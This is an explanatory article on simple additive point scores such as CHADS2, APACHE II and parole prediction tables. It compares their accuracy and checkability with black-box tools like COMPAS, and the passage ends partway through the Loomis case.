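# Point scores in medicine and criminal justice: why simple additive models are trusted and what accuracy they give up

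## What a point score is and how its accuracy is measured

A point score is a model that predicts an event by adding or subtracting a small whole number of points for each factor present. Doctors use such scores to estimate the risk of a stroke or of death in intensive care, and judges and parole boards use them to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. A user can work one out on paper in under a minute. Hospitals and courts can now also use machine-learning models that are too complex to work out by hand, and researchers disagree about how much accuracy, if any, point scores give up by comparison.

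CHADS2, a point score for predicting strokes, is arguably the most widely used predictive model in medicine, according to Rudin and Ustun (2018) in *Optimized Scoring Systems*. It applies to people with atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat without coordination, so that clots can form there and travel to the brain. Anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so the doctor needs some idea of the stroke risk. The score gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension (high blood pressure), age 75 or over and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that clears by itself).

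A 76-year-old patient with hypertension and diabetes, but no history of heart failure or stroke, scores 3 points, one each for age, hypertension and diabetes. *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (Gage et al., 2001) contains the original table, in which 3 points corresponds to 5.9 strokes per 100 patient-years without antithrombotic drugs, or roughly a 5.9% risk each year. The rates range from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6. They come from 1,733 American patients aged 65 to 95 who had left hospital without a prescription for warfarin, the usual anticoagulant of the time. Only 94 of them returned to hospital with a stroke, a small number to divide among seven scores. The 95% confidence interval is 4.6 to 7.3 at 3 points and 10.5 to 27.4 at 6 points.

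The card dates from 2001, and guidelines now use longer versions. In its 2024 guidelines, the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) proposed CHA2DS2-VA, which gives two points for age 75 or over, one for age 65 to 74 and one for vascular disease; the patient above scores 4 on it. In Britain, *Atrial fibrillation* (2021), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), uses CHA2DS2-VASc, which adds a point for female sex. American guidance also uses CHA2DS2-VASc, and the performance measures in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) include recording a validated stroke score every year. All these versions have the same form as the 2001 card.

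### The general form and its two uses

Written out, that form is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and each w is a whole number, which may be negative. CHADS2 has five factors, with weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. A score that uses only a few factors is called sparse.

The total must then be converted into a risk. One way is to use a table that lists a risk for each total. Gage and colleagues based theirs on their patients' stroke rates. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2019) instead uses the logistic function: risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + score)), where w₀ is a fixed starting value. With either method, the amount of risk a point adds can depend on the total so far. Each extra CHADS2 point multiplies the stroke rate by about 1.5, so going from 0 to 1 adds 0.9 strokes per 100 patient-years, while going from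 5 to 6 adds 5.7.

The other use is as a yes/no rule, in which anyone whose total reaches a threshold is flagged or treated. Rudin and Ustun give an example that predicts whether people leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. It adds 2 points for release at age 18 to 24, 2 for five or more prior arrests and 1 for a prior misdemeanour arrest. It subtracts 1 for having no prior arrests and 1 for being 40 or older, and predicts an arrest if the total is above 1. A man of 22 with six prior arrests, none for a misdemeanour, scores 4, so the rule predicts an arrest. A man of 45 with the same record scores 1, so the rule predicts no arrest.

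Users of a risk table must choose their own threshold for acting, and they choose differently. A woman of 60 with atrial fibrillation and hypertension but no other risk factor scores 2 on CHA2DS2-VASc, and NICE advises doctors to offer an anticoagulant at 2 or above. American guidance, as summarised for family doctors in AAFP's *Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, recommends treatment from 2 points for men but from 3 for women, so she falls below its threshold. On the European version she scores 1, and the ESC says doctors should consider treatment at that score. The thresholds may well change again. In August 2026 the ESC reported the first randomised trial of modern anticoagulants in people at intermediate stroke risk, in which treatment cut adverse outcomes by 69% over 24 months.

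### Two senses of "black box"

The usual alternative to a point score is a black-box model, whose predictions a user cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons a model may be a black box. It may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or it may be proprietary, so outsiders cannot see how it works. Her example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending.

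A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complex to follow, and either can be true without the other. If a laboratory publishes every number inside a neural network, the network is no longer secret, but it is still as hard to follow. A company could also keep a five-line point card confidential, and a defendant scored with it would be no better off than one scored by a neural network. Only complexity matters for accuracy, since a flexible model may pick up patterns that a short sum misses, whereas hiding a formula does not improve its predictions.

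### Measuring accuracy

"Accuracy" covers several quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. To define them, suppose a score gives each of 1,000 people one of four possible totals, and 100 of those people have the event it predicts within a year.

| Total | Risk printed on the card | People | Had the event | Did not | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% |
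| 1 | 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 150 | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

With the threshold at 2, the rule flags 200 people, of whom 60 have the event. Sensitivity is the share of cases that the rule flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 760 of 900, or 84%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it does flag, the remaining 16%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are cases, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises sensitivity to 90%, but specificity drops to 54% and the positive predictive value to 18%. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which the table does not show.

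The positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. If only 20 of the 1,000 people had the event, and sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 2 stayed the same, the rule would flag 12 people who had the event and about 152 who did not. Its positive predictive value would fall from 30% to 7%.

Researchers who want a single figure that does not depend on a threshold usually report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The true case has the higher total in 63,900 of them, the two tie in 17,200, and the non-case is higher in 8,900. Counting each tie as half, as is common, gives an AUC of 0.81. The formula that Ustun and Rudin print counts only the pairs in which the true case scores higher, and would give 0.71.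 The choice hardly matters for a model that outputs finely graded probabilities, because ties are rare. A card with four possible totals produces many ties, so anyone comparing the two kinds of model should check how they were counted.

The AUC depends only on the order in which a score ranks people. If every risk printed on the card were halved, the AUC would still be 0.81, but the printed risk at 3 points would be 30% when the real risk is 60%. Calibration measures how closely the predicted risks match the rates later observed. The invented card is well calibrated at 0, 1 and 3 points, but at 2 points the printed risk is 30% and the observed rate is 20%. Ustun and Rudin summarise calibration as the average gap across all the people scored. Here 150 people in 1,000 have a gap of 10 percentage points and the rest have none, so the average is 1.5 percentage points. They treat calibration as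 the main aim in building a risk score, but still report the AUC, because a useless score that gives everybody the same risk can look well calibrated when the event is rare.

The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A person with a printed risk of 60% contributes 0.4² = 0.16 if they have the event and 0.6² = 0.36 if they do not. Averaged over all 1,000 people, the invented card's score is 0.074. Correcting the 30% to 20% would lower it to 0.073, while ignoring the card and giving everyone a 10% risk would raise it to 0.090. These differences look small partly because most people in the example never have the event, and any sensible prediction for them is nearly right. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret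 without another score from the same group of people for comparison.

Testing a score on new patients, known as external validation, can change these figures considerably. Gage and colleagues reported a c statistic, a form of the AUC, of 0.82 for CHADS2. *A New Risk Scheme to Predict Ischemic Stroke and Other Thromboembolism* applied the same score to another group, the ATRIA cohort, and found 0.69. Event rates were also lower in ATRIA, even though its count included other clots besides strokes.

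| CHADS2 points | Strokes per 100 patient-years, 2001 table | Strokes and other clots per 100 person-years, ATRIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 3.72 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 6.19 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 4.23 |
| 6 | 18.2 | 10.84 |

The dip at 5 points in ATRIA rests on 19 events and is probably chance, but the gap at 0 points is harder to dismiss. According to the ESC, most stroke scores imply that treatment becomes worthwhile at a stroke risk between 0.6% and 1.0% a year. A patient with no points is well above that range in the 2001 table and below it in the ATRIA figures, so whether this patient takes an anticoagulant could depend on the card's calibration. The gap may arise partly because the 2001 patients were all 65 or older and had all just been in hospital.

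### Form and inputs

When a point score predicts worse than a black-box model, the cause may be its form, which is a short sum of whole numbers, or the information it uses as inputs.

Point scores lose information when they group ages into bands. The ESC notes that age-related risk is a continuum and that its score gives two points from age 75 "for reasons of practicality". A patient gains a point on the 75th birthday and no more for age over the next twenty years, although the doctor knows the patient's exact age. A plain sum also cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another: diabetes adds one point whether or not the patient has heart failure. A more complex model would still be limited by its inputs. CHADS2 uses five yes/no answers, which can describe only 32 kinds of patient. It sorts them into seven risk levels, and even the most elaborate neural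 network could distinguish at most 32 from the same answers.

Any improvement beyond that has to come from new information. The ESC lists factors that the established stroke scores leave out, including cancer, chronic kidney disease and blood markers such as troponin, and cites cohort data in which patients with kidney disease had about twice the risk of ischaemic stroke. No way of combining the five answers can show which patients have kidney disease, but a point score could include it as an extra item. Gouda and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of ischemic stroke and major bleeding among patients with atrial fibrillation*, found that CHA2DS2-VASc separated high-risk from low-risk patients only modestly, and that adding routinely available clinical factors substantially improved the separation.

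Many comparisons change both the form of the model and its inputs. If a network that reads two hundred laboratory values beats a five-item card, the result does not show whether the card was less accurate because of its simple arithmetic or because it lacked the laboratory values. To measure the accuracy lost to the simple form, researchers have to give a simple model and a complex one the same information. To measure the accuracy lost to limited inputs, they have to keep the simple sum and add more factors to it. The distinction is slightly less clear when a card keeps only five factors and drops the others. If both models could draw on the same list of candidate factors, the loss from dropping some belongs to the form, because keeping the card short was a choice about the model. The loss belongs to the inputs if the extra factors were never available to the card.

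## Scores built by hand, and the case that crude weights are enough

The makers of early scores chose whole-number weights by counting cases or asking experts, while later makers fitted a regression and rounded its coefficients. In the 1970s, several psychologists argued that such crude weights lose very little accuracy, and that anyone who picks sensible factors and adds them up will usually predict better than an expert.

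### Points from counting cases and from expert judgement

In Illinois in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess built one of the earliest scores. According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons and sorted them on 21 items, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man earned one point for each item on which he fell into a category whose members had broken parole less often than parolees in general. Burgess then tabulated the violations at each score level for 1,000 of the men.

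| Points out of 21 | Men | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

These figures imply an AUC of about 0.79, counting ties as half. It would probably be lower for new parolees, because Burgess used past violations to decide which categories earned a point and then tested the score on the same records.

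Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, criminologists at Harvard, objected almost at once that Burgess gave every item the same weight, even though some items predicted parole violations much better than others. George Vold tested the objection in 1931 on 1,192 cases from Minnesota. Weighted and unweighted scores ranked the men in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. In 1954 Bernard Kirby fitted statistically optimal weights to data on 455 federal parolees, but the resulting table was only slightly better than one with arbitrary weights. Lloyd Ohlin found that 12 items predicted as well as the original 21.

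None of these tables predicted very well. Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan compared 22 published tables with simply predicting the most common outcome for everyone, and found that the tables reduced errors by only 16% on average. Schuessler blamed the available items, few of which separated violators sharply from everyone else. The inputs limited the scores' accuracy more than their form did.

The US Parole Commission, which decided when federal prisoners could be released early, used a similar card called the Salient Factor Score. The 1981 version has six items and runs from 0 to 10, with high totals for people likely to succeed. It gives up to 3 points for having few or no earlier convictions, up to 2 for few or no earlier spells in custody, and up to 2 for being older at the time of the offence. It gives one point each for being free for the three years before the offence, for not being on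 probation, on parole or an escapee at the time, and for having no history of heroin or opiate dependence. A 30-year-old with one earlier conviction and nothing else on record scores 9, which falls in the "very good" band. The Commission then looked up the customary time in prison in a grid of score bands and offence severity, so one point at the edge of a band could affect a release date.

The anaesthetist Virginia Apgar chose the points for her newborn score without any statistical fitting. In *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant*, Apgar (1953) listed every objective sign of a baby's condition at birth and kept five that staff could check easily without interrupting care: heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. Each sign gets 0, 1 or 2 points sixty seconds after birth. Apgar gave all five the same maximum, although she called heart rate the most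 important and colour "by far the most unsatisfactory", because nearly all babies are bluish at first and natural skin pigmentation made the sign harder to read.

The total still separated the babies well. Nine of the 65 who scored 0 to 2 died (14%), compared with two of the 182 who scored 3 to 7 (1.1%) and one of the 772 who scored 8 to 10 (0.13%). Twelve deaths are too few to show whether unequal points would have done better. Apgar mainly wanted to give hospitals a common scale for comparing anaesthetics and methods of delivery, so a simple scale that every delivery room could use probably mattered more to her than slightly more accurate predictions.

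Intensive-care scores combined points chosen by experts with risks estimated from patient data. William Knaus and colleagues published APACHE II in 1985, a shortened version of a score whose points had come from a panel of clinicians. It uses the worst value of each of twelve routine measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care. Most measurements earn 0 to 4 points depending on how far they are from normal. For example, a heart rate of 70 to 109 scores 0, and one of 180 or more scores 4. Age and chronic illness add points, for a maximum of 71. Knaus and colleagues then fitted a regression to data from thousands of patients to convert the total into a risk of death in hospital, adjusting for diagnosis and emergency surgery. If neither adjustment applies, 20 points correspond to a risk of about 36% and 25 points to about 53%.

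### Points rounded from a regression

A regression can also supply the points. It finds the decimal weights that best fit past cases, and the builder converts them to whole numbers. Sullivan, Massaro and D'Agostino set out the standard method in 2004, in *Presentation of Multivariate Data for Clinical Use*. They wrote it for the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. The steps below use invented numbers for a ten-year risk of heart disease.

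1. Fit the regression. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.06 for each year of age, 0.018 for each unit of systolic blood pressure and 0.65 for smoking.
2. Divide each measurement into bands and choose a typical value for each band, usually the midpoint. Ages 40–49, 50–59 and 60–69 become 45, 55 and 65. Blood pressures below 120, of 120–139, of 140–159 and of 160 or more become 110, 130, 150 and 170.
3. Choose a base category for each factor, which will score 0. Here these are ages 40–49, blood pressure below 120 and not smoking.
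4. Multiply each band's distance from the base by the regression weight. For people in their sixties this is 20 × 0.06 = 1.2, and for a blood pressure of 140–159 it is 40 × 0.018 = 0.72.
5. Decide how much one point is worth. A common choice is the effect of five years of age, here 5 × 0.06 = 0.30.
6. Divide by that constant and round. Being in one's sixties earns 1.2 / 0.30 = 4 points. A blood pressure of 140–159 earns 2.4, which rounds to 2, and smoking earns 2.17, which also rounds to 2.
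7. Give each total a risk. If the regression's value for a person in all the base categories is −4.0, a total of 8 corresponds to −4.0 + 8 × 0.30 = −1.6. The logistic function from the previous section turns this into a risk of 16.8%.

A 63-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 152 scores 8 points and gets a printed risk of 16.8%, close to the 18.0% from the original regression. But a 60-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 140 and a 69-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 159 also score 8 each, and the regression gives them risks of 13% and 26%. Most of that gap comes from grouping age and blood pressure into bands. Rounding the weights can add more errors, and newer methods avoid some of these by having a computer search directly for good whole-number weights.

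Researchers still build scores this way. In *Pre-AF 13*, Shakhmatova, Kriukov and colleagues (2026) used Moscow hospital records of 17,562 people with cardiovascular disease to predict who would develop atrial fibrillation. Of these patients, 1,438 did. For a version that doctors could use on paper, they fitted a linear model, kept nine factors, divided every coefficient by the smallest one and rounded to the nearest whole number. If the smallest coefficient were 0.2, for example, a coefficient of 0.7 would become 3.5 and round to 4 points. The weakest factor therefore sets the size of a point, so an error in estimating its coefficient can change the points for all the others. The Framingham method usually bases the size of a point on the effect of age, which is easier to estimate.

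The 24-month card gives a 70-year-old patient 17 points for age. The patient gets 9 more for having 30 early heartbeats a day that start above the ventricles, 4 for a left atrium of 65 ml, 3 for a creatinine level of 90 and 1 for a systolic blood pressure of 130, for a total of 34. Among patients with 25 to 34 points, 13.6% developed atrial fibrillation. Heart failure would add 7 points and move this patient into the next band, where the rate was 29.6%. The highest band, 50 points or more, contains only 11 people. The companion table for the whole follow-up period covers 17,539 of the 17,562 patients, so its rates come largely from the same people whose records were used to set the points.

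The linear model behind the card had an AUC of 0.643 over 24 months on patients held back for testing. A more flexible model with 13 factors reached 0.725, and one with all 73 available factors reached 0.735. The extra 60 factors raised the AUC by only 0.01, which suggests that the linear form reduced accuracy more than the short list of inputs did. The comparison is imperfect because the card uses only nine of the 13 factors. Shakhmatova and colleagues give no AUC for the card after rounding.

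### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, did most to start the argument over simple formulas. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies in which experts and statistical rules had predicted the same outcomes, and found that the rules generally did at least as well. In an early example from parole research, Ferris Laune asked prisoners in 1934 which of 150 fellow inmates would succeed on parole, reasoning that men who lived together knew things that were not in the files. By 1950 researchers could check these hunches against the outcomes of 110 men. According to Schuessler, the hunches did slightly worse than Burgess's points, though neither method improved much on the overall rate.

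The largest summary of studies comparing human judges with formal rules is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues. It pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour, and the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the judges in 6% to 16%. In about half of the studies, the two performed similarly. More experienced judges did not close the gap, and judges did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews. The rules included carefully fitted regressions as well as crude counts, so the meta-analysis supports using a formula but does not show how good its weights need to be.

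In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen by a method such as regression that optimises the fit, and "improper" if they are chosen by intuition, chosen at random or all set equal. His best-known example predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Among 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more. Harford (2026) retells the example in *The surprising power of simple predictions*.

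Dawes's stronger evidence comes from five comparisons he had assembled with Bernard Corrigan. Each figure below is a correlation between predictions and outcomes. For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan fixed only the sign of each factor's weight, chose its size at random, and averaged the results of 10,000 draws.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
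|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row of Dawes's table, and even random weights matched or beat the judges. On new cases, equal weights predicted grades and faculty ratings better than regression did, but they were clearly worse at separating neurosis from psychosis, with 0.34 against 0.46 for regression. That study had 861 patients, while the grades study had only 90 students and the faculty ratings study 111. A regression needs many cases to estimate its weights reliably, and Dawes suggests at least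 15 or 20 for each factor before it can be expected to beat equal weights. His table thus fits the claim that equal weights are hard to beat when data are scarce, which is narrower than the claim people often draw from it.

Dawes argues that the judges did poorly because people are good at deciding which facts matter but bad at combining them. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors recorded specific features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

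### Why the exact weights matter so little

The mathematics explains much of this. Take two factors and standardise them, which means subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation so that they are on the same scale. Let r be the correlation between them. One person adds them up with weights a₁ and a₂, and another uses b₁ and b₂. The correlation between the two totals is

[a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + r(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)] / √[(a₁² + a₂² + 2r·a₁a₂)(b₁² + b₂² + 2r·b₁b₂)]

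Suppose two standardized factors have a correlation, r, of 0.5. One person counts the first factor double (weights of 2 and 1), and another counts both equally (1 and 1). The covariance of their totals is 2 + 1 + 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 4.5. The variances are 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The correlation between the totals is therefore 4.5 / √21, or about 0.98, so they rank people in almost the same order despite the different weights.

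If one set of weights is the best possible linear set for a group of people, any other total's correlation with the outcome is the best total's correlation multiplied by the correlation between the two totals. If 2 and 1 were the best weights here and gave a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, equal weights would give 0.49.

A wrong sign does far more harm than a wrong size. If the second person adds one factor and subtracts the other when both should be added equally, the numerator of the formula is zero for any r, so their total is uncorrelated with the correct one. This is why Dawes and Corrigan could randomise the sizes of the weights but had to fix their signs.

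Dawes adds that factors must be standardised before they get equal weights, since adding raw test scores to raw grade averages would be meaningless. Point cards usually skip this step, so their equal points are not quite the equal weights Dawes describes. For example, a yes/no factor that half of patients have varies much more than one that only 2% have, so giving each one point gives the common factor over three times the standardised weight of the rare one.

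Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to put a general limit on the loss. He took k uncorrelated, standardised factors, assumed that their best weights were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced every weight with 0.5. Each replacement reduces the share of the outcome's variance that the total explains by the square of the error in the weight. If a factor's best weight is 0.6, for example, the reduction is 0.1², or one percentage point. Averaging over the whole range, Wainer concluded that the expected loss was below k/96.

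The correct figure is k/48, as Pijl and Nijsse pointed out in *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses*, a Dutch article from about 1977. In his proof, Wainer added up the squared errors between 0.25 and 0.75, which gives 1/96, but did not divide by the width of that range, 0.5. With three factors (k = 3), the expected loss is about 6% of the variance instead of 3%.

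A loss of six percentage points is still modest under Wainer's assumptions, because three such factors would explain about 81% of the variance on average. Few medical or parole scores explain nearly that much. Wainer said his result held for any range of weights 0.5 wide, but the same loss matters more when the factors are weaker. If the best weights fall between 0 and 0.5 and the builder replaces them all with 0.25, the expected loss per factor is again 1/48, but each factor could have explained only 1/12 on average. Equal weights would then give up a quarter of the explainable variance. Wainer moderated his view in a 1978 paper, according to Laughlin's *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression* (1979).

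Pijl and Nijsse also tried simplified weights on real data, predicting which type of secondary school Dutch pupils would reach from their test results, age and family background. Equal weights usually lost little accuracy, though in two of the analyses they lost more than the corrected 6%. Rounding regression weights to two decimals lost almost none. Rounding to one decimal often lost too much, because any factor with a weight below 0.05 was rounded to zero.

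Equal weights also let a builder include more factors without estimating anything extra. A blog post that reuses Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, quotes a study of nine published regression models for US elections from 1976 to 2012. Giving the factors in each model equal weights reduced its forecast error by 4% on average. One equal-weights model with all the factors from all nine had 29% less error than the most accurate single regression. Pooling the information helped far more than changing the weights. However, there were only ten elections, and regression weights are least reliable when there are so few cases.

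### Where the argument weakens

The case for crude weights is strongest when factors correlate positively and have similar best weights. The formula above shows what happens otherwise. Each figure in the table is the correlation between a total with equal weights and a total with weights in the ratio shown.

| Correlation between the two factors | Weights 2:1 | Weights 10:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
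| 0 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| −0.8 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

Negative correlations are easy to find in medicine. Doctors tend to give a protective drug to their sickest patients, so if a card adds points for severe illness and for going without the drug, the two factors correlate negatively. A card with equal points could then rank patients quite differently from one with the right weights.

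Very unequal weights may also be more common than they seem. Ayres (2020), in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights*, simulated many datasets and compared regression weights with equal weights on fresh samples. Regression did relatively better as the factors differed more in how strongly they predicted the outcome, as the samples grew and as the factors correlated more with one another. The last result is surprising because the formula implies that, for any given weights, positive correlation between factors makes the weights matter less. But correlation can also push the best weights apart. Suppose two factors correlate at 0.5 and 0.2 with the outcome and at 0.6 with each other. Their best standardised weights are then 0.59 and −0.16, so the weaker factor should count slightly against the outcome even though it predicts the outcome on its own. The best weights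 explain 27% of the variance and equal weights only 15%.

Dawes's case for equal weights is weaker for the large datasets now available. Ayres reviews earlier simulations in which regression needed between 120 and 200 cases to match or beat equal weights on new data. Many of the studies Dawes and Meehl discussed were not much larger. A hospital with tens of thousands of records has little reason to fear unstable weights on a dozen factors, so it needs another reason to prefer crude ones, such as ease of use at the bedside. Equal weights also don't help choose the factors. Pijl and Nijsse note that selecting a few from a long list still requires something like a regression.

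Dawes measured success mainly by correlation, which suits a university choosing the best applicants. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug also needs calibrated risks, and good ranking does not guarantee them. This problem appeared in Illinois with a successor to Burgess's table that researchers drew up in 1938 from the records of 9,000 men. Schuessler reports that when Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violations were on average about 13% lower than predicted, and they were lower throughout the table. Ohlin found the same problem among 8,013 men paroled between 1936 and 1944. His remedy was to update the risks every year, using the latest parolees' first twelve months, and keep the points unchanged.

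None of this work tested modern machine learning. Dawes and Meehl compared formulas with human judgement, and Wainer compared different sets of weights in the same linear model. Dawes said that linear models work well when a higher value on each factor points towards the outcome whatever the other factors are. When factors interact, even the best linear weights miss the pattern, but a flexible model might find it given enough data. The small effect of changing the weights therefore explains why a hand-made score can come close to a regression, but it doesn't limit how far both might fall behind a model that isn't a sum.

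## The case that a score people can add up is easier to check

Supporters of point scores also argue that a short sum is easier to check, an advantage that does not depend on accuracy. This covers at least five claims: that a user can redo the sum, spot a wrong input, see which facts the score leaves out, compare each weight with medical or legal knowledge, and contest the result. In practice, a score can allow some of these checks but not others. For example, a defendant may be able to see every input without knowing how much each one counts. A later section covers whether doctors and judges actually make such checks.

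### Sums, inputs and missing facts

Rudin and Ustun point out that most scoring systems are easy to memorise. Suppose a chart shows a CHADS2 score of 4 for the 76-year-old with hypertension and diabetes from the first section. A nurse can recount the points in seconds, get 3, and use the 2001 table to correct the stroke rate from 8.5 to 5.9 per 100 patient-years. With a neural network, the nurse could only run the software again. Recounting is probably the least important of the five checks, though, because software seldom adds wrongly. It mainly catches mistakes by people using paper cards.

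Wrong inputs are a bigger worry. Rudin notes that COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, needs more than 130 factors, and supposes that staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, 73% of completed forms will contain at least one, compared with 5% for a five-item card. This comparison somewhat overstates the card's advantage, because a single error on a short card changes the total more. Overlooking an earlier stroke lowers a CHADS2 score by two points, while one error among 130 answers may change nothing. But a short list is also much quicker to read through for errors.

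Rudin's example of a missing fact is the seriousness of the current crime, which COMPAS leaves out. The judge has to combine it with the score, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already reflects the crime's seriousness won't adjust for it.

A doctor can easily see that kidney disease is not on the CHADS2 card, but adjusting for it correctly is harder. These patients have roughly twice the stroke risk, yet doubling the printed rate could overestimate their risk because they also tend to be older and have hypertension, both of which the card already counts.

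Seeing what a score leaves out is also of little use to someone who can't act on it. ProPublica reported that a risk tool in Louisiana called TIGER ignores prisoners' efforts to rehabilitate themselves, and that a new law shifts much of the parole board's power to the tool. Board members who know about this omission can still be unable to release a prisoner because of his efforts at rehabilitation.

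### COMPAS and Glenn Rodríguez

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help prison and probation staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The Wisconsin Supreme Court described it in its 2016 ruling in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reproduced on FindLaw. Staff fill in answers from the person's criminal file and an interview. The report shows three bars, scaled from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. A separate part covers needs such as housing, employment and drug treatment. Northpointe treats the weights and the method of calculation as trade secrets.

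New York's version of COMPAS also produces a score for prison misconduct. In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, described how that score affected Glenn Rodríguez's bid for parole. Rodríguez had been in prison for 26 years for his part, at 16, in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, and had a job and a home waiting for him. In July 2016 the parole board turned him down, citing his high misconduct score.

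The trouble was question 19, on which the evaluator judges whether the prisoner seems to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes". Rodríguez could see the answer but not how much it affected his score, so he compared reports with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his own except on question 19. Staff then reassessed another man and changed only that answer from "yes" to "no", and that man's score fell from 8 to 1.

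Rudin and Ustun describe the score as incorrectly calculated. In Wexler's account, the error was in the answer to one question, and nothing suggests that the software combined the answers wrongly. A point score based on the same wrong answer would have been equally misleading. The question was also vague, and a point score that used it would have had the same problem. Rodríguez found that some men with recent violence on their records had low scores because their evaluators had ticked "no".

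With a printed card, Rodríguez could have looked up the weight of the question. A federal prisoner with a Salient Factor Score, the parole card described in the previous section, could strike out a conviction that belonged to somebody else, recount, and see whether he moved into another band of the release grid. Rodríguez needed a network of willing fellow prisoners to learn what correcting one answer would do to his score.

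Even so, knowing the weight did not get his score corrected. The prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing in September 2016 that the answer should change, but nobody reran the assessment. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same high score, but this time it granted him parole.

It is therefore hard to know how much the score affected the decision in either hearing. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 transcripts of New York parole denials and found that in 85% of them the person had low COMPAS scores for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative and contained only denials, but it shows that the board can refuse parole despite low scores. Correcting a score therefore helps a prisoner only to the extent that the board relies on it.

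### What the court allowed in *State v. Loomis*

The Loomis ruling, reproduced on FindLaw, is the best-known legal test of a secret risk score. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS risk tool rated him high-risk on all three of its risk measures. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the results of the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

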